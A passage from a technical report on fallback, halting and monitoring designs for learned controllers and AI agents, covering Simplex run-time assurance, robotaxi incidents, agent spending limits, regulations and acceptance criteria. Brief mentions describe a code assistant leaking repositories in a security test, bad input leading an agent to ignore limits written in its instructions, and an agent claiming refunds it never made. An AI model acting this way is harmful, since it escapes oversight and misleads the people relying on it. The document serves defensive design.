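Slowing the system is the wrong response where delay is a hazard. At 20 m/s, a steering controller that receives its position half a second late is correcting for a point 10 m behind the car, and each correction can swing the car wider than the last. Slowing also doesn't reduce the harm done by each action. A classifier that adapts to bad images half as often will still collapse after the same number of updates. And if all customers share one rate limit, an attacker can use it up and slow the service for everyone.

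### Damping

Damping keeps the system running but reduces what each action can do. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small rover that a neural network drives along a corridor. Separate software caps the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s when a laser scanner detects something nearby, lowers the cap to 1 m/s when the object is closer, and stops the rover when it is closer still. To imitate an attack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved between the walls, but the caps limited its speed in the bends, and it finished the course without an emergency stop.

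Wider safety zones would have protected the rover better, but the corridor is only about two metres across. The researchers kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false halts (stops triggered by ordinary input). They considered these sufficient because the network normally drives at no more than 1 m/s. That assumption did not hold under the simulated attack, so the designer of a similar system should set the zones for the speed an attacker could command.

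For a classifier that adapts while running, damping means freezing its weights. Freezing stops further errors from accumulating, but accuracy falls if conditions keep changing. Freezing too late preserves weights that are already bad, so a safer design restores a saved copy first.

For an agent, the usual forms are read-only access and a cap on retries. Read-only access would have kept the accounting agent from disrupting the billing databases, though not from making paid calls. It would have done little to stop the code assistant in Mandiant's security test, which only had to read the company's repositories to copy them elsewhere. A retry cap ends loops, but it can also make an agent give up on a task that could still succeed. Three immediate attempts will all fail during a ten-second outage, but if the agent waits 5 seconds before the second attempt and 15 before the third, the third will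 succeed.

### Handing over to a verified baseline

The Simplex architecture is a design for handing control from a learned controller to a simpler one. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. It has an untrusted controller that performs well, a baseline controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. At each time step, it works like this:

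1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state to which that action would lead.
3. If the baseline could still keep the system safe from the predicted state, the monitor lets the action through.
4. Otherwise, the monitor discards the action and the baseline takes over.
5. The learned controller gets control back once the state is well inside the safe region.

The important concept is the set of recoverable states, $R$. As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it, every state in $R$ satisfies the safety constraints, and the baseline, starting from any state in $R$, keeps all later states in $R$ too. Let $x$ be the current state, $p$ the proposed action, $b(x)$ the baseline's action and $F(x, p)$ the predicted next state. The switching rule, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) presents as a short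 algorithm, is then

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } F(x, p) \in R, \\ b(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the system starts in $R$, it stays there, because either the proposed action leads to another state in $R$ or the baseline takes over and keeps the system in $R$. This holds whatever the learned controller proposes, so nobody has to verify a neural network. However, the baseline, the set $R$ and the prediction must all be correct.

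The baseline can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two need not offer the same functions, so a car's baseline might only be able to brake in its lane. A second copy of the learned controller would be a poor baseline. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that replicas remain vulnerable to the same design faults.

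The rule for giving control back needs a margin, or the two controllers could alternate rapidly at the edge of $R$. Nesti and colleagues also tested a pendulum that a neural network balances upright. They computed an index that is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of their estimate of $R$. The baseline took over when the index reached 1 and kept control until the index fell to 0.1. Their monitor checked the current state instead of the predicted one to save computing time. This never caused a failure in their experiments, but they acknowledge that one bad command could in principle carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacts.

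### How early the switch must come

A car approaching an obstacle shows why the switch has to act while everything still looks fine. Suppose the car is travelling at $v = 20$ m/s, its baseline brakes at $b = 4$ m/s², and $\tau = 0.5$ s passes between the switch and the start of braking. The distance it needs is

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 10 + 50 = 60 \text{ m}.$$

The monitor must therefore switch at least 60 m before the obstacle. If it switches at 50 m, the car covers 10 m before it brakes, has 40 m left, and hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the required distance rises to 110 m. At 15 m/s the car needs only 36 m, so slowing down when its sensors become unreliable gives the baseline more room to stop the car.

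The 60 m assumes that the monitor checks continuously. A common precaution, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to shrink the recoverable set by the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time step. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s, this adds 2 m at this speed, and slightly more if the learned controller could be accelerating.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, measured how much margin a real machine needs. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of its path. In an idealised simulation, they reversed the untrusted controller's steering for three seconds in each run. A monitor that looked ahead by one control step, 0.05 s, kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. They then injected faults on the physical robot as it drove in circles, with these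 results:

| Look-ahead | Takeovers by the baseline | Breaches of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The rule that had been sufficient in the simulation let the real robot stray by more than 11 m. The guarantee applied to equations that left out wheel slip and motor delay. The researchers found the longer look-ahead of 0.75 s by trial, so it rests on 70 takeovers by one robot and not on a proof. Anyone who accepts a Simplex design should ask for fault-injection results from the physical machine, whatever the proof covers.

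An extra fallback also adds transitions that someone has to test. All three breaches at 0.5 s occurred when the robot had two baselines to choose from, one slower and one faster, and the monitor switched straight to the faster one. With either baseline alone, there were no breaches at that setting. In the idealised simulation, having both had been an advantage, because it let the untrusted controller stray slightly further before a baseline took over.

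With the monitor set to 0.6 s, Jäger and colleagues let a neural network trained to imitate a human operator drive a robot on an urban test track. Over three runs the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path, and the baseline took over about once per run, for roughly a second. The protection interrupted the network very little, though three runs with a network that drove well are not a demanding test.

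Agents that use tools have no braking distance, and nobody can compute $R$ for them from physics. A workable substitute is to ask which actions someone can still undo. A draft or a ledger entry with a backup is recoverable, but a settled payment or a sent email is not. The monitor should therefore check before each irreversible action, just as it has to check while the car can still brake in time.

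### Halting and resetting

A halt prevents all further action and preserves the evidence, but it also stops the entire service. It can cause harm when stopping is itself dangerous or interrupts something that has to be finished. For example, an agent that halts after debiting one account and before crediting another has created a new error. Checkpoints, the saved states from which work can resume, should therefore fall between complete transactions. The system should keep several, because the latest may already contain the corruption that caused the halt.

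A reset goes further and discards the current state. This is right when that state is corrupt, as with an adapting classifier whose weights have drifted, but it also loses any useful information the state held, such as an agent's record of which repairs it has already tried. If the bad input is still there after the reset, the agent will read it again and fail in the same way. The command to reset should also come from outside the affected part. In the rover, a layer of software beneath the operating systems can shut down the half that runs the neural network and restore a trusted backup, and malicious software inside that half cannot interfere.

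### Two tests of "when in doubt, stop"

Designers of autonomous vehicles often have the vehicle stop when in doubt. Two incidents in San Francisco show where this rule works and where it fails.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked too late, hit her at about 30 km/h and ran over her. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the next few seconds from reports that Cruise had commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. At 1.83 seconds it began to move again, with the pedestrian underneath, and dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

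The software was following its design. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), it responded to a collision by either pulling over out of traffic or staying where it was, depending on the type of collision, and it had wrongly classified this one as a side impact. Cruise later reported that a map error contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car stopped again only because wheel slip triggered a separate degraded mode. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 30 m.

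Here "when in doubt, stop" was the right rule, and the car broke it after a twentieth of a second. The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the term only means a stable stop, which need not minimise risk. Pulling over was also a poor fallback in the Simplex sense, because it depended on the car's model of its surroundings, which had just failed, while staying put would not have. Koopman suggests that public anger about stranded robotaxis may have encouraged the design, which is plausible but unproven.

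In the second incident, by contrast, some cars stood still at intersections while they waited for human help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that the cars wait until someone answers. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

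Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had ordinary causes such as traffic, so the stop count overstates the number of cars stuck waiting for an answer. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. It also reported at least 63 manual retrievals.

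*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo car had blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service, but stopping new rides did not clear the cars already on the streets. Most of the reports the city received came after the suspension, between 6 and 8 pm.

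Each car behaved cautiously, and most of that caution was probably unnecessary. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo said its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and that it was now adapting the procedure to its present scale. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The distinction matters little for an acceptance test, because the remote staff are the fallback and so part of the system under test.

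### What to settle before choosing a halt

The choice depends first on whether stopping is safe where the system will stop. Staying still can be the safest option for a car with a pedestrian underneath it, but a hazard if the car is in front of an ambulance. "Halt" is therefore too vague for a specification, which has to define where the system may stop, for how long, and what it does if it has to clear the way.

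The designer also needs to know whether the fallback can serve every unit at once. Waymo declined to tell a city hearing how many remote operators it has per vehicle, so the following numbers are invented. If ten operators serve 800 cars and each request takes an operator 30 seconds, together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each car sends a request every ten hours, so the fleet sends little more than one a minute and the operators are mostly idle.

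In a power cut, each car sends a request after every ten minutes of driving. The operators can release only 20 cars a minute, so once the backlog has settled, about 200 cars are moving and 600 are waiting, each for half an hour. To keep the waits short, the company would need about 40 operators, although the requests on an average day take up less than one operator's time.

A test with one car would never reveal this. The tester has to trigger the handover in many units together, or at least simulate the load on whoever takes over. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the street might require moving them in a particular order. Remote staff who treat each car as a separate case may find that difficult. SFMTA asks regulators to require more of emergency plans as fleets grow.

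Hiring 40 operators for a rare event is expensive, and reducing the number of requests may be cheaper. Waymo says it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and cuts the requests they send. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Designers can also specify what the car does when no answer comes. Waymo's cars failed closed, meaning an unfinished check blocked the action. Failing open would mean driving on without an answer. A designer could choose something in between, such as having the car leave the intersection at walking pace after a minute and wait at the kerb, if it can reliably see where it is going.

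This raises the question of who may restart the system. The Cruise car restarted itself before anyone could look at the scene, and Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote staff would have been justified. The rover stays still until an operator acknowledges the emergency stop, whereas the pendulum resumes automatically. Automatic restart is reasonable where the monitor can measure that the danger has passed, as it can with a pendulum's angle. After a collision, the monitor usually cannot measure this, so a person should decide. Someone with that authority must be reachable even when everything else is failing. In San Francisco, firefighters and other first responders moved some of the cars themselves, which took them away from the emergency.

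### Spending and step limits for agents

An agent that can run up costs needs a halt that does not depend on its own judgement. A spending limit caps the money it can use on a task, and a step limit caps the number of actions, which also stops loops of calls that cost nothing. The software that carries out the calls should enforce both limits. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions is just text in its context, and bad input can lead the agent to ignore it.

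Before each call, that software checks how much of the task's allowance is left. If enough is left to cover the most the call could cost, the software reserves that amount and afterwards returns whatever the call did not use. If not, it refuses the call. Without the reservation, 50 parallel calls that check the same $25 balance at the same instant would all go through. The accounting agent's calls cost about $3.33 each on average, so a $25 limit would have stopped it after seven. The software keeps its own count, so it does not have to wait a day for the billing data.

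Many limits fail to cap total use because they renew. Suppose an agent may make 20 calls per attempt, and a supervising program starts a new attempt whenever one fails. If a corrupted record makes every attempt fail, the agent will have made 15,000 calls after 750 attempts without exceeding the limit on any attempt. The same thing happens when an agent can start helper agents, each with a fresh allowance. An hourly limit slows spending but also renews, so with a limit of $100 an hour, a loop that starts at 6 pm on Friday can spend $6,200 by 8 am on Monday.

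Retry limits at different layers can multiply, even if they do not renew. If a tool tries each request four times, the agent calls the tool up to four times and a scheduler runs the agent up to four times, one bad record can cause 64 requests.

The remedy is to attach the count to the job itself, in this case the ledger record, and to include every attempt, helper and restart in it. The count then becomes part of the inventory of state, and a reset must not change it. Only a person should be able to raise the limit. The tester can check that the limit holds by making a job fail repeatedly, restarting the agent between failures, and adding up the calls from a log outside the agent.

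Hard limits cut off long tasks that were going well, and they can stop an agent halfway through a series of changes. The designer can reserve part of the allowance for cleanup, so that at 80% of the limit the agent stops taking on new work and finishes or reverses what it has begun. An attacker may also try to use up a shared allowance with one document that takes a lot of processing, which is a reason to set a limit for each job as well as for the whole service.

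Limiting the number of operations a system can perform doesn't prevent harm that takes only a few. The code assistant in Mandiant's test probably needed only a few ordinary operations to leak the repositories. The company's list of approved domains allowed the transfer, but restricting which accounts the assistant could push to would have blocked it without affecting normal use.

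## Criteria already used in trading, vehicles, aircraft and EU law

The step limit suggested for the accounting agent, which only a person can raise, closely resembles a rule in European trading law. Rules for trading, vehicles and aircraft contain other criteria that a designer can borrow, though many let the company that builds or runs the system set the pass mark.

### Algorithmic trading

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that use software to decide, for example, when to trade and at what price. Article 15 requires a firm to limit repeated executions of a strategy to a number it chooses. At that limit, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

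Article 10 requires a firm to stress-test its systems every year at twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the past six months, and at twice its highest trading volume in that period. This scales the test to the size of the business, but a quiet half-year makes the next test easier. If a firm's peak falls from 3 million messages to 1 million, it need only test at 2 million, which is less than it has already handled. A tester who borrows the rule can avoid this by using the highest peak on record.

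The systems must "withstand" this load, but Article 10 sets no maximum loss of service. It also applies the test to the firm's safety controls, some of which have a definite pass condition. Article 16 requires real-time alerts within five seconds of an event. Article 12 requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue. A tester can therefore double the load, cause a suspicious event, time the alert and then use the kill functionality.

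Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades. Under Article 14, the firm also needs a way to manage its remaining orders and positions, and a way to shut down without disrupting the market. It must review and test these arrangements every year, and they must cover the loss or alteration of critical data. Articles 13 and 17 require the firm to reconcile its own logs with records from trading venues, brokers and other partners. Those records are independent of the software under test, so a false entry in the firm's log should show up as a mismatch.

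ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, keeps the factor of two. It also advises firms to consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component, and to watch for small recalibrations that add up to a material, untested change. A classifier that adapts with every batch has no obvious point for a retest. One solution is to keep a fixed set of inputs and retest when the current model's outputs differ from the tested version's on, say, 2% of them.

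The briefing also addresses limits that a system can evade by splitting up its work. Trading software often slices a large order into many small ones, and ESMA expects firms to limit both the slices and the original order. Similarly, an agent that gets a new allowance for each retry also needs a limit on the whole task.

The firm does most of the checking itself. Its risk managers write an annual validation report, its internal auditors (if it has any) review the report, and senior management approves it. National regulators can then examine the result. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU. The PRA's *The Technical Standards (Revocation of MiFID Org Regulation) (Consequential Amendments) Instrument 2025* (2025) slightly changed the UK version of Article 9, on the annual self-assessment, in October 2025.

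### Automated lane keeping

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving vehicles that steer and control their own speed, at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The first fallback is the driver, and the second is a controlled stop:

1. When the system detects a failure or an event it cannot handle, it signals the driver to take over. This signal is the transition demand. The system keeps driving in the meantime.
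2. Within 4 seconds, it escalates the warning.
3. If the driver has not taken over, it starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the first signal. It brakes to a standstill, aiming for a deceleration of at most 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may start this manoeuvre immediately.
4. Once the vehicle has stopped, the system switches off. The vehicle cannot move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start.

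These limits determine how early the system has to act. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, a car that keeps its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 361 + 163 = 524 \text{ m}.$$

The car must be able to stop before it reaches an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit. The transition demand therefore has to come more than half a kilometre ahead, unless the car slows down first. For unexpected obstacles, the regulation requires a forward detection range of only 150 m at this speed. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 130 m, which leaves about half a second to react. The driver could not take over in that time, so the system has to deal with the obstacle itself.

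The regulation also requires the system to check that its fallback, the driver, is available. The system must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning and, after at most 15 seconds, issues a transition demand. A robotaxi company could similarly check continuously that someone on its remote staff is free to answer, and reduce service when nobody is.

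The ban on restarting applies after a minimum-risk manoeuvre but not after emergency braking, when the vehicle may drive off again by itself. A collision that legally requires a response, such as stopping, must also trigger a transition demand. Whether the car can restart may therefore depend on how its software classifies the event. The Cruise car misclassified its collision, so a tester should include collisions that are hard to classify and check that the vehicle stays still after each one.

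One clause of the regulation requires strategies to address significant string instability, a form of divergence in which each vehicle in a line amplifies changes in the speed of the one ahead. If each vehicle amplifies a slowdown by 10%, a dip of 5 km/h grows to about 34 km/h after 20 vehicles. This is the scalar system with $a = 1.1$, with vehicles in place of time steps. The regulation sets no maximum amplification. A natural criterion would be that, outside emergencies, the car's speed never dips further than that of the car ahead.

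The vehicle must also carry a recorder that logs transition demands, minimum-risk manoeuvres and detected collisions, and the driver cannot activate the system unless the recorder works. But the recorder's timestamps need only be accurate to within a second, so the measured time between two events could be wrong by up to two seconds. A tester therefore needs a more accurate clock to check the 10-second limit.

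To get approval, the manufacturer must show that the system poses no more risk than a competent and careful human driver. The approval authority examines the documentation and runs spot checks and tests. The limits here come from the version in force since January 2023. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among the regulations the UN might modify in June 2026, so a manufacturer should check for later amendments.

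### Driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They consist of a new UN Regulation, numbered 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. There are two texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others let manufacturers certify their own. The treaty that governs UN Regulations gives countries six months to object to a new one, so number 185 could not take effect before late December 2026.

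The new rules centre on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. The proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires tests in simulation, on tracks and in real traffic, as well as monitoring and reporting after deployment.

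A ten-second warning is useless in a car without a driver, so these rules need to be more flexible than Regulation 157. However, a safety case covers only the situations somebody thought to include. It could cover a citywide power cut that overwhelms the remote staff, but only if the manufacturer or the assessor raises the possibility. Monitoring should catch some omissions, but only once vehicles are on the road. The last round of changes affected the fallback and data-recording requirements, so anyone working from an early 2026 draft should check the final text.

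### Aircraft

ASTM International's standard practice F3269 covers aircraft functions that are too complex to verify fully. It uses run-time assurance, of which the Simplex architecture is one example. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function (the baseline in Simplex) as rigorously as the hazard requires.

The practice has no universal equivalent of the ten-second rule. The applicant works out the limits for each aircraft, and the aviation authority decides whether to accept the evidence.

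For example, suppose a fixed-wing drone must not cross a boundary. It flies at 15 m/s, its recovery function makes a level turn at a bank angle of 30°, and the switch takes 0.2 seconds. The radius of the turn is

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g \tan 30^\circ} = \frac{15^2}{9.81 \times 0.577} \approx 40 \text{ m}.$$

A drone heading straight for the boundary also covers 3 m before it starts to turn, so in still air the monitor must act at least 43 m from the boundary. A 5 m/s tailwind raises this to about 67 m, because the wind carries the drone forward while it turns. A monitor that passes a test on a calm day could therefore fail in ordinary weather. The tester should command the complex function to fly toward the boundary in the strongest wind in which the drone is allowed to operate.

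Run-time assurance can contain even an attacker with full control of the complex function, as long as the monitor receives correct data. If the monitor and the complex function share a satellite-navigation receiver, false position signals can defeat both. The test should therefore include faults in the monitor's inputs.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies more widely than the rules for trading, vehicles and aircraft but is less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Systems that keep learning after deployment must be designed to minimise the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers must also protect their systems against manipulation, including poisoned training data and inputs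 designed to cause mistakes.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not set a threshold that a system must meet. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance, so each provider has to write its own criterion, as researchers have done for power grids.

The provision on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn, such as an adapting classifier. It probably would not have applied to the accounting agent, whose loop ran through its context while its weights presumably stayed fixed.

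Many systems fall outside Article 15. ESMA notes that the AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk. Cars and aircraft come mainly under their own EU safety laws, and ordinary bookkeeping is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A designer who applied these criteria to an agent like the one in the accounting case would probably be doing so by choice.

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as toys and lifts. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself.

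The delay was partly because the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline for the supporting standards. The relevant projects are prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, but only after the Commission has cited the final version in the EU's Official Journal.

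### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 measures

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, which can prove a property for every input in a defined region. For an image $x$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the tester might try to prove that

$$\text{class}(x') = \text{class}(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon,$$

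where $i$ runs over the pixels. If the proof succeeds, no attacker who stays within the tolerance can change the label, however many attempts they make. Testing a million altered images could not establish this.

The guarantee applies only to that region and that set of weights. It does not cover a conspicuous sticker, which changes some pixels by more than $\varepsilon$, or the new network produced by a single adaptation step. The standard also covers reachability, meaning which states a network can bring about over several steps in its environment. But it does not set $\varepsilon$ or a pass mark, or measure whether a service recovers after an overload or whether a ledger is still correct.

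### How the criteria compare

| Rule or standard | Source of stress | Intensity | Condition to meet | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2017/589 | Messages and trades | Twice the six-month peak | Systems and controls withstand the load | The firm, under regulatory supervision |
| UN Regulation 157 | Failures, traffic events, an unresponsive driver | Specified scenarios and speeds | Handover or a controlled stop within set limits | Approval authority |
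| New UN rules on driverless systems | Situations in the safety case | Depends on the intended use | No unreasonable risk | Depends on the country's approval system |
| ASTM F3269 | Unsafe behaviour by a complex function | Up to limits set for the aircraft | Recovery keeps the aircraft within safe limits | Aviation authority |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Errors, faults, feedback loops, attacks | Not specified | An "appropriate" level of robustness | Usually the provider |
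| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Changes to a network's input | A region the tester defines | The chosen property holds throughout the region | Whoever applies the standard |

The trading rules do the most to detect corrupted records because they require firms to compare their records with outside sources. They might not reveal corrupted model weights, since a firm can keep accurate records of bad trades. Article 15 covers data poisoning and some feedback loops but specifies no test for either. Regulation 157 requires manufacturers to document how any continuously learning algorithm processes data, which helps an inspector find the algorithm's state but does not show that it is intact. Run-time assurance limits what an aircraft with corrupted state can do but does not repair that state.

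These criteria cover recovery in less detail. The trading regulation requires "timely resumption" where appropriate but sets no time limit. Regulation 157 requires the system to aim to return to its original safe motion after minor disturbances, and it controls restarts after a minimum-risk manoeuvre. In ASTM F3269, recovery means returning the aircraft to safety, though it may still be unable to complete its mission. A designer who needs accuracy or throughput to return to normal within a certain time has to add that requirement.

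For deliberate attacks, the trading regulation requires annual penetration tests, which simulate cyberattacks. Regulation 157 relies on UN Regulation 155 for cybersecurity, and the approval authority may spot-check particular threats. Article 15 explicitly includes inputs designed to fool a model. But none of these provisions specifies how many attempts the simulated attacker gets, or whether the attacker can study the system's response and try again. Two companies could therefore report passing the same kind of test even if one faced ten fixed attacks and the other faced a month of attacks revised after every failure.

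## Writing the acceptance criterion

Many existing rules don't set a pass mark, so the designer or the customer usually has to write one. Every obvious choice of a single number would let some unacceptable system pass.

### Why one number is not enough

Suppose a shop's support agent can issue refunds, and the only criterion is that it never issues an unauthorised one. An agent that halts at every customer's first message would pass.

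A minimum success rate would exclude that agent, but an average over several levels of stress can hide a collapse at one of them. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) ran 100 simulated tasks and gave each tool step a fixed chance of failing, from zero to 50%. A workflow with no means of recovery averaged 70.1% success across these levels, so it would meet a 70% criterion. But it averaged 80.4% when the chance of failure was 30% or less, and 49.3% when it was 40% or 50%.

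The definition of success matters just as much. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) injected tool faults into agents built on two open-weight models, basing the mix of faults on problem reports about publicly available tools. The agents still completed 96% of runs with the smaller model and 91% with the larger, but "completed" only meant that the run ended without a crash, a timeout or an exhausted step limit. A language model used as a judge rated the quality of the work at 3.2 out of 10 on average, down from 8.1 without faults. Even among runs that completed both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%.

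Even a quality score can be misleading. One agent in the study converted units from memory instead of using its conversion tool, and the judge gave it 9.8 for task fulfillment but 1.2 for tool use. Similarly, a refund agent could tell a customer the money is on its way without contacting the payment system. The tester should therefore count a refund as complete only if it appears in the payment provider's records.

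Averaging several measures has the same weakness as a single pass rate, because good scores on most of them can offset a rare disaster. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore average an agent's consistency, robustness and predictability, but treat safety as a separate hard constraint.

### Six clauses

A workable criterion has at least six clauses. Each names a quantity, a bound and the range of stress over which the bound applies.

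| Clause | Quantity | Bound | Stress range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service floor | Share of tasks completed correctly | A minimum | From none to the highest stress at which users still need service |
| Resource ceiling | Tokens, calls, money or time per task | A maximum | Every level |
| Conditions on state | Forbidden changes to records, memory or weights | Zero | Every level |
| Time to respond | Time from the first sign of trouble to a stop or handover | A maximum | Every level at which trouble occurs |
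| Time to recover | Time from the end of the stress to near-normal service | A maximum | After every level |
| False halts | Share of ordinary tasks that the system stops or downgrades | A maximum | Ordinary input only |

The ranges differ because the system's obligations differ. If every tool fails, a refund agent is allowed to stop serving customers, but it still must not pay anyone twice.

The service floor can be absolute or relative to ordinary performance. Rabanser and colleagues use a relative measure, accuracy under faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. On this measure, an agent that falls from 40% to 36% scores 0.90 and one that falls from 95% to 76% scores 0.80, although the second is far more accurate with or without faults. A relative floor therefore needs a separate minimum for ordinary performance.

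The tester has to decide whether the limit in each of the two time clauses applies to the average or to every case. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists the mean time to detect a failure and the mean time to recover among its measures. If nine recoveries take one minute each and the tenth takes an hour, the mean is 6.9 minutes, so the system would meet a ten-minute limit on the mean despite the slow recovery. If a single long outage is unacceptable, the limit should apply to every recovery in the test.

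*System Resilience*, an article by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues in an online handbook of systems engineering, provides a sentence pattern that helps avoid gaps in the criterion. It names the system and its mode, the adversity and its source, the stress with its units, the affected capability, the period, any constraints, and the target with its method of measurement. A service floor in this form might read: "The refund agent, in normal operation, when up to 30% of its tool calls return errors for one hour, shall complete at least 67% of requests correctly, as measured against the payment provider's records." Without the one-hour period, a tester could stop after five minutes, before a queue has filled or an adapting model has drifted.

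### The curve of service against stress

The service floor sets a minimum for performance but doesn't limit how abruptly the system can fall to it. To check this, the tester plots the share of tasks completed correctly, $Q(s)$, against the stress intensity, $s$. The definition of graceful degradation requires that the loss, $Q(0) - Q(s)$, not exceed $c \cdot s$. With $c = 1.05$, an agent could complete 96% of its tasks with up to 39% of tool calls failing, then only 54% when 40% fail. It would still meet the definition, even though a one-point increase in failed calls lowered its completion rate by 42 points.

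To exclude such a cliff, the criterion can limit the slope between neighbouring test levels:

$$\frac{Q(s_i) - Q(s_{i+1})}{s_{i+1} - s_i} \le L.$$

For example, suppose a task needs five successful tool calls, and each call fails independently with probability $s$. An agent that never retries completes the task with probability $(1-s)^5$. If it retries each failed call once, a step fails only when both attempts do, so the probability becomes $(1-s^2)^5$:

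| Share of calls that fail | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without retries | 100% | 59% | 33% | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| Success with one retry | 100% | 95% | 82% | 62% | 42% | 24% |

Without retries, the steepest fall is 41 points over the first interval, a slope of 4.1. With one retry, it is about 21 points over the interval from 30% to 40%, a slope of 2.1. A limit of $L = 2.5$ would reject the first agent and accept the second. Real agents may do worse than calculated here, because retries can't fix a permanent fault, and 91% of the faults in the mix used by Iannillo and colleagues were permanent.

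The retry moves the steepest part of the curve to the middle, where a test with few levels can miss it. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tested agents at only two fault levels, 0 and 0.2. For the agent with one retry, those two levels give a slope of 0.9, less than half the true maximum.

Wide spacing can also hide a sudden drop in service. If $L$ is 2.5 and the levels are 10 percentage points apart, service can fall 25 points at once between two levels and still satisfy the limit. At a spacing of 2 percentage points, the largest drop that can go undetected is 5 points. The tester can start with widely spaced levels and add more where service falls fastest, though small differences take more runs to distinguish from chance.

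### A study of power-grid agents

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, measured many of these quantities on one system. They tested a trained agent that manages congestion on a simulated power grid by, for example, changing how lines connect at a substation. Their perturbations altered the measurements that the agent received but not the grid itself. Three programs supplied the perturbations:

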